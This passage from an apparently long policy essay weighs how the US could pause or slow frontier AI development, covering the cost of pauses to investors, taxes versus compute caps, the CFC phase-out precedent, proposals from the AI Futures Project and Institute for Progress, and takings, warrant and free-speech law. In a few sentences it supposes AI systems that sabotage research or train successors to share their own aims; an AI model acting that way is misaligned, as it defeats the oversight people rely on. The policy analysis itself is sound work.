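These figures apply only if everyone pauses. If only American companies paused, risk would probably fall by less, and it might rise if the pause let a less careful developer take the lead.

Governments could also pay for safety research without stopping development. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim this was the right amount. In his main example, where AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over a decade and spending can remove at most half of it, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output every year for ten years. If the risk is half as large, the figure is 8.3%.

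These enormous amounts depend on Jones's guess that spending a year's output would eliminate half of the removable risk. Nobody knows how to measure that, and if money does little to reduce the danger, the best amount to spend could be zero. Some of the research may also need time more than money, in which case more funding couldn't substitute for a delay.

### Sales of today's models and hopes for tomorrow's

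During a pause, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep selling their existing models, and their costs would fall. Halting only large final training runs might save little, because most of the development budget goes to experiments. Halting research would save much more, and companies could use the freed chips to serve customers at lower prices.

The investors would be worse off than the customers, because they have also paid for growth. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a company whose profits never grow has to earn $200 billion a year to be worth the $2 trillion or so that Anthropic has sought. A company with fast-growing profits can be worth the same while earning far less today:

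Value = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate)

With an invented profit of $20 billion and growth of 9% a year, the value is 20 / (0.10 − 0.09), or $2,000 billion. No company grows at 9% for ever, but the example shows what a pause might do to the price:

| What investors expect | Value of the company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $2 trillion | None |
| Profits stop growing for one year | $1.84 trillion | −8% |
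| Profits stop growing for two years | $1.69 trillion | −16% |
| Profits never grow again | $0.2 trillion | −90% |

In every row, the company earns $20 billion in the first year. The most important factor for investors is whether they believe the pause will end. A fixed one-year pause might therefore do much less financial damage than an open-ended pause that also turned out to last a year. Scher and colleagues tie the end of a halt to progress in controlling AI, which has the disadvantage that nobody can predict when that progress will come.

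Revenue from existing models might also keep growing during a pause as more businesses learned to use them, though price competition could hold it down.

Fixed commitments make a pause riskier for the companies. Anthropic reportedly owes roughly $41 billion a year under computing contracts it can't cancel. It could still use the computers to run existing models, but if sales of those models didn't grow enough to cover the bill, it would have to raise more money just when investors had become less willing to provide it.

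Chip makers could suffer even if AI companies kept all their customers, because chip sales depend mainly on how fast the world's stock of chips is growing. If AI companies had planned to add 30% to their stock in a year and a pause reduced that to 10%, sales of new chips would be two-thirds lower than planned, even if all existing chips stayed in use. Data centre builders and their lenders would face the same problem.

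The loss to shareholders could overstate or understate the loss to the economy. Some of the money would go to other projects, and some of the lost profit would only have come from beating a rival. But share prices leave out most of what customers would have gained from better models. A fall in AI shares could also hurt the rest of the economy if banks had lent heavily against them, or if people felt poorer and cut their spending.

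Investors may react before any pause begins. Gans cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed product liability might extend further. Serious talks about a pause could likewise make it harder to finance data centres that the eventual agreement would have allowed.

The pauses of 2026 are a poor test of this. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when they paused work in August and September, so neither had a daily share price that could fall. Investors could have sold shares in chip makers instead, but those prices also respond to interest rates, export rules and the companies' own results. The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted some of the pauses, could also have moved prices.

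The pauses were also short and partial, and both companies kept selling their products, so even a calm market would have been weak evidence of how investors would react to a two-year halt. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, their price will show more directly how investors judge each delay. Public trading will also give many more people a financial reason to oppose a long delay.

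## How a government could slow AI development and keep a market economy

A government that thought a slowdown was worthwhile could forbid some AI work outright, or it could make AI development slower or more expensive and leave the other decisions to companies.

| Instrument | What companies could still decide | What someone would have to monitor | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | Everything below the threshold | Chip clusters and the size of training runs | Better methods make permitted runs dangerous |
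| Licensing | What to submit for approval | Each model's abilities and the company's safeguards | The regulator is too slow, or too close to the leading companies |
| Waiting period | What to build, but not how soon to use it | When training ended and what each model does inside the company | Companies improve models in steps too small to count |
| Cap on compute with tradable permits | Who trains what, within the total | All training compute | One company buys enough permits for a huge run |
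| Tax on large training runs | Everything, at a price | The size of each run | Companies pay the tax and carry on |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Anything an insurer will cover | Insurance policies, and the cause of any damage | The worst damage exceeds what any insurer can pay |

### Bans, licences, waiting periods and insurance

Inspectors can enforce a compute limit without judging anybody's research. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. Landes also gives the bill a number in each chamber, which suggests that its sponsors have now formally introduced it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already reached the bill's limit with GPT-4o in 2024. Satellites might miss a run just above the limit.

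The bill would also require companies building advanced AI to obtain a federal charter and give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction.

Licensing lets a company build any model it can persuade the regulator is safe, but the regulator has to judge each one. Milder proposals require less work from the regulator but also achieve less. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model 21 days before release. The agency could offer advice but not stop the release. A company that refused access would pay at least $100,000 a day. For a developer with $20 billion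 in annual revenue, a year of payments at that minimum would be less than 0.2% of revenue.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a framework that relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI would have to test each model before release, but it couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to test models on time.

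A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe AI models, and would also place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). OpenAI has asked Congress to require alignment tests before models are released. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and suggests that OpenAI's list of requests suits well-funded companies.

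Badly written definitions can also leave out the most dangerous work. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order to slow or shut down a system could face fines of up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face that prompted it.

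A waiting period like Amodei's leaves companies free to build what they like, but inspectors would need access to internal records to enforce it.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect AI developers. If a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, an insurer would need to charge at least $10 million a year to cover that risk, and could charge less if the developer made its models safer. American nuclear operators already have to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and they share the cost of larger accidents up to roughly $16 billion. Congress limited their liability at about that level because insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Insurers wouldn't cover the worst AI accidents either, and they would have far less experience to help them set a price. Insurance could therefore help with events like the break-in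 at Hugging Face, but it can't replace a limit on work that might cause a global catastrophe.

### Weitzman's choice between a tax and a cap

Economists often recommend a tax on harmful activity because it lets each company decide whether the activity is worth the tax. A cap with tradable permits also lets companies choose, since those that gain most from training can buy permits from the others. If regulators knew exactly what training was worth to companies, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when regulators don't know this.

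Suppose regulators estimate that companies value their *q*th unit of training compute at 100 − *q*, but the true value could be 10 higher or 10 lower. They expect the best amount to be 50 units, because the 50th unit is worth 50 to companies and does 50 of damage. With a tax of 50 per unit, companies would use 60 units if training is worth more than expected and 40 if it is worth less, while with a cap of 50 units they would use 50 in both cases.

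The table shows how much society loses in each case, compared with the best amount in hindsight:

| How damage grows | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit does 50 of damage | 0 | 50 |
| Each unit does 4 more damage than the one before | 160 | 10 |

When damage grows steadily, the tax works better, because companies respond to information that regulators lack. When it grows steeply, an extra ten units are very harmful, so it is better to fix the amount. Weitzman's formula for straight lines like these is:

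Advantage of a tax over a cap = *σ*² (*c* − *d*) / 2*c*²

Here *σ*² is the variance in what companies might gain (100 in the example), *c* is how fast the value of an extra unit falls, and *d* is how fast its damage rises. A tax is better than a cap if *c* is larger than *d*, and worse if *c* is smaller.

Damage from AI might rise very sharply at some point, for instance once a model could build its successors without human help. This seems to favour a cap only if regulators know roughly where that point is. Suppose passing it causes a catastrophe that does 1,000 of damage. If the point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each extra unit adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, or 10 of expected damage. Because expected damage grows steadily, the formula favours a tax. If regulators instead know that the point is between 50 and 55 units, the first 50 units are harmless and each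 of the next five adds 200 of expected damage. A cap of 50 would then prevent the catastrophe, while a tax might not.

A cap can still be useful when regulators don't know where the danger begins, because the formula leaves out irreversible mistakes. Regulators can raise a tax that was too low last year, but that wouldn't undo a catastrophe that had already happened. They might reasonably start with a strict cap and raise it as they learn more. Tests that show where the danger begins would strengthen the case for a cap.

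A race between companies is another reason to doubt that a modest tax would work. A tax of $1 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP would add $100 million to the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A company that expected to gain $60 billion by releasing first, as in the earlier example, would pay it.

### How governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments have already combined a cap, permits and a tax to end production of a profitable product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of the harm grew, they agreed to end almost all production sooner, by the start of 1996.

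The US Environmental Protection Agency gave CFC producers and importers allowances based on their 1986 market shares, and reduced the total over time. Companies could trade allowances, so a producer that could switch cheaply to other chemicals could sell its allowances to one that couldn't. By making CFCs scarce, the quotas would have brought existing producers large profits. Congress added a tax in 1990, partly to collect some of that money. It began at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, more than the chemicals had cost, and reached $5.35 by 1995. American production fell faster than the quotas required, probably in part because of the tax and new substitutes.

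In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States, some of it labelled as recycled. Millions of cars still had air conditioners that used CFCs, and Russia and developing countries could still make the chemicals. Scientists later used air samples to detect a more serious violation. They reported in 2018 that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended worldwide by 2010. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after officials there took action.

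When the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, only a few companies made them, just as only a few can make advanced AI chips. People could keep using their old refrigerators, as they could keep using existing models during most proposed pauses. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule that would bar countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

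A tonne of CFCs did the same damage every year, but a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a quota would have to fall by two-thirds annually just to hold capability steady. Trading CFC permits also did no extra harm, because a tonne did the same damage whichever company made it. With AI, a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is probably much more dangerous than a hundred runs of 10²⁵, although both would use the same number of permits. A permit scheme for AI would therefore need a limit on each run as well as on the total. It would also have to count compute consistently. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* proposes counting every computation that could have changed a model's output, so that a company couldn't leave out the compute used for earlier models that produced its training data.

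The chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, developed some and came to support the phase-out. AI companies have no safer product that would earn as much as a more capable AI system. The ozone layer could also withstand a six-year violation, while in Gan's model a secret AI project could overtake the leading country within a year.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

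In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose four ways the United States could slow its own AI companies before reaching an international agreement. They spent less than a week on the proposals and call them tentative. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models and methods to copy or steal.

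| Option | What companies would have to do | What auditors would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, perhaps by using all their compute to serve customers | How each company divides its compute |
| Minimum shares | Use perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | How each company divides its compute, and whether it publishes the safety work |
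| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | When training ended, and which model does which work |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level | The models, the safeguards, and where AI is automating research |

They would start with the pause, move to either the minimum shares or the rule about older models, and later replace that with the risk limit.

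Under the minimum shares, auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results. If it used its safety compute to make models more capable, its rivals would benefit too. But those rivals include Chinese companies, so the exceptions to publication would be very important.

The example shares leave 5% of compute for everything else. A company with a million chips would still have 50,000 free, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about every two months at the speed assumed earlier. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly, which would help as companies bought more chips. Auditors would also need to know who the customers were, because a company could sell computing to a friendly firm that used the answers as training data.

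The rule about older models would directly limit recursive self-improvement. It would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog raised two problems. Companies might accumulate much stronger models without learning how they behave in real use, and it is hard to say when training ends because developers often keep adjusting a model long after its main training run.

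Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option if the government runs it well, because a company could go faster by proving that its work was safe. Their example limit of 1% a month adds up to a risk of about 11% over a year, more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. The government could easily set a lower limit, but compliance would be very hard to check because nobody has a reliable way to measure such a risk. Lifland and colleagues admit that this option depends most on competent and honest officials.

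They also claim that the US government could require companies to slow down "today with essentially no further preparation". One reader objected that no existing law mentions limits on training or compute, and that a new law and its rules would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members after the midterms. They will be short of the 60 votes that most contested bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto.

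Anthropic can withdraw the access it has given METR. AI auditors would need a legal right to enter, as bank examiners have, because a company has the most reason to withdraw access when an audit is about to restrict its training.

### The Institute for Progress's thresholds and incentives

The Institute for Progress does not recommend slowing down yet. To prepare for its version of pacing, it wants CAISI to publish guidelines that set risk thresholds and describe how a company that crossed one would move its chips and staff to safer work, including defences against AI-enabled attacks. The guidelines would also cover how to keep these companies commercially viable during the change.

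Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They therefore look for measures that the country wouldn't regret if the danger proved overblown. Each measure should meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
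- It costs little, or brings other benefits, even if automated research proves harmless.
- It doesn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Funding for government testers easily meets these criteria, since officials need to understand AI whether or not it is dangerous. A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP fails the third, because if AI proved safe, the country would have gone without better models for no benefit. The institute also warns that if politicians wait for a crisis, they may turn to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. This worry is realistic, since voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

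To apply the thresholds, inspectors would need to know how each company divides its compute between pre-training, post-training, experiments and customers. They would also need to know which research tasks AI does, how often people check its work, and how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The institute would like companies to publish most of this voluntarily. It would legally require them to disclose only how they manage risks, what incidents they have, and how they intend their models to behave. It would also protect whistleblowers and place CAISI staff inside companies.

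That keeps the state's role small, but a company near a threshold could refuse to share the figures that would show whether it had passed it. The incentives may also be too weak. The institute suggests contracts such as subsidised compute for alignment teams, and asks for a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, about 0.2% of what Anthropic reportedly owes each year under its computing contracts. Paying companies to give up a lead over their rivals could cost far more, so the plan would probably need some compulsion once a company had passed a threshold.

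### Whether the government would owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The government can also owe money when a regulation is so restrictive that it amounts to a taking.

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Building around Lake Tahoe was making its clear water murky, so a regional agency stopped nearly all construction on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Owners who had bought lots for houses argued that any temporary ban on all economic use required compensation. The court ruled against them six to three, holding that the answer depends on the circumstances of each case, including how long the ban lasts and what owners reasonably expected when they invested. It added that a moratorium of more than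 a year might deserve "special skepticism".

The court also explained why automatic compensation could do harm. Officials might rush their plans to avoid paying, and if they stopped using moratoria, owners would hurry to build before new rules arrived. AI companies that expected a pause would have a similar reason to start large training runs early. The dissenting judges argued that, for an owner, a long ban is no different from the government renting the land without paying.

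An AI company would struggle to claim a total loss, because it could keep selling its existing models. The court noted that its automatic rule for permanent bans wouldn't apply even to a property that lost 95% of its value. The company in the earlier example lost less than that when its profits permanently stopped growing. Investors in Anthropic could point to its enormous computing contracts as evidence of what they expected, but the company's chief executive has publicly asked for rules on the pace of AI development.

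It is unclear how the settled general rule on moratoria would apply to AI. Land recovers its value when a ban ends, while chips go out of date. A judge would also have to decide whether to measure the loss against the whole company or only the unfinished model. If the government took chips or models for its own use, the company would have a much stronger claim to compensation, although the government usually owes nothing for property that it lawfully confiscates as a penalty.

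### Whether inspectors would need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a particular violation, for example by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. AI inspectors could probably get warrants the same way if Congress gave them the authority.

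Unannounced or constant inspection is harder to justify. Courts allow inspection without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but the Supreme Court has recognised only four: alcohol, guns, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels in 2015. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, even in these industries the government must have a substantial interest, the searches must be necessary for the regulations to work, and the rules must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant.

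In a dispute over Kansas's inspection law, the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, told a lower court to reconsider whether a kennel was a closely regulated business. It also revived the owners' claim that the state could not make them give up their Fourth Amendment rights in exchange for a licence. Congress therefore can't assume that a clause in an AI licence would solve the problem. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, questions whether the exception for closely regulated businesses justifies government demands for data from technology companies such as Uber and Airbnb, although it seems to at first glance.

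Frontier AI has almost no history of close regulation, so it probably doesn't qualify today. A licensing law that stayed in force for years might change that. For now, the legal basis for inspections with a warrant is fairly firm, but continuous monitoring without a warrant, through power sensors and network taps, is largely untested. Companies can still agree to such monitoring, as Anthropic has agreed to admit METR.

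### Whether a pause would restrict speech

The First Amendment protects computer code to some extent. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that a professor's encryption code was protected because programmers use code to exchange ideas. But code also makes machines do things, and courts have let the government regulate that function more freely than it could regulate an essay. The Supreme Court has not decided how much protection code receives.

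A limit on training compute would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on research. It would apply regardless of the ideas a company was testing, and the government could argue that the limit regulates what machines do. Villasenor's argument that companies have a right to train on lawful data is still untested. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit.

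A law against publishing better training methods would be much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because officials would have to read a paper to decide whether it was illegal. Companies can also bring free-speech claims against rules that force them to publish. The minimum shares that Lifland and colleagues propose would make companies release nearly all their safety research, which goes well beyond the factual warnings that courts usually allow the government to require.

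Supporters of a research ban cite nuclear secrecy as their precedent, but the courts have barely tested it. In 1979 a US federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.
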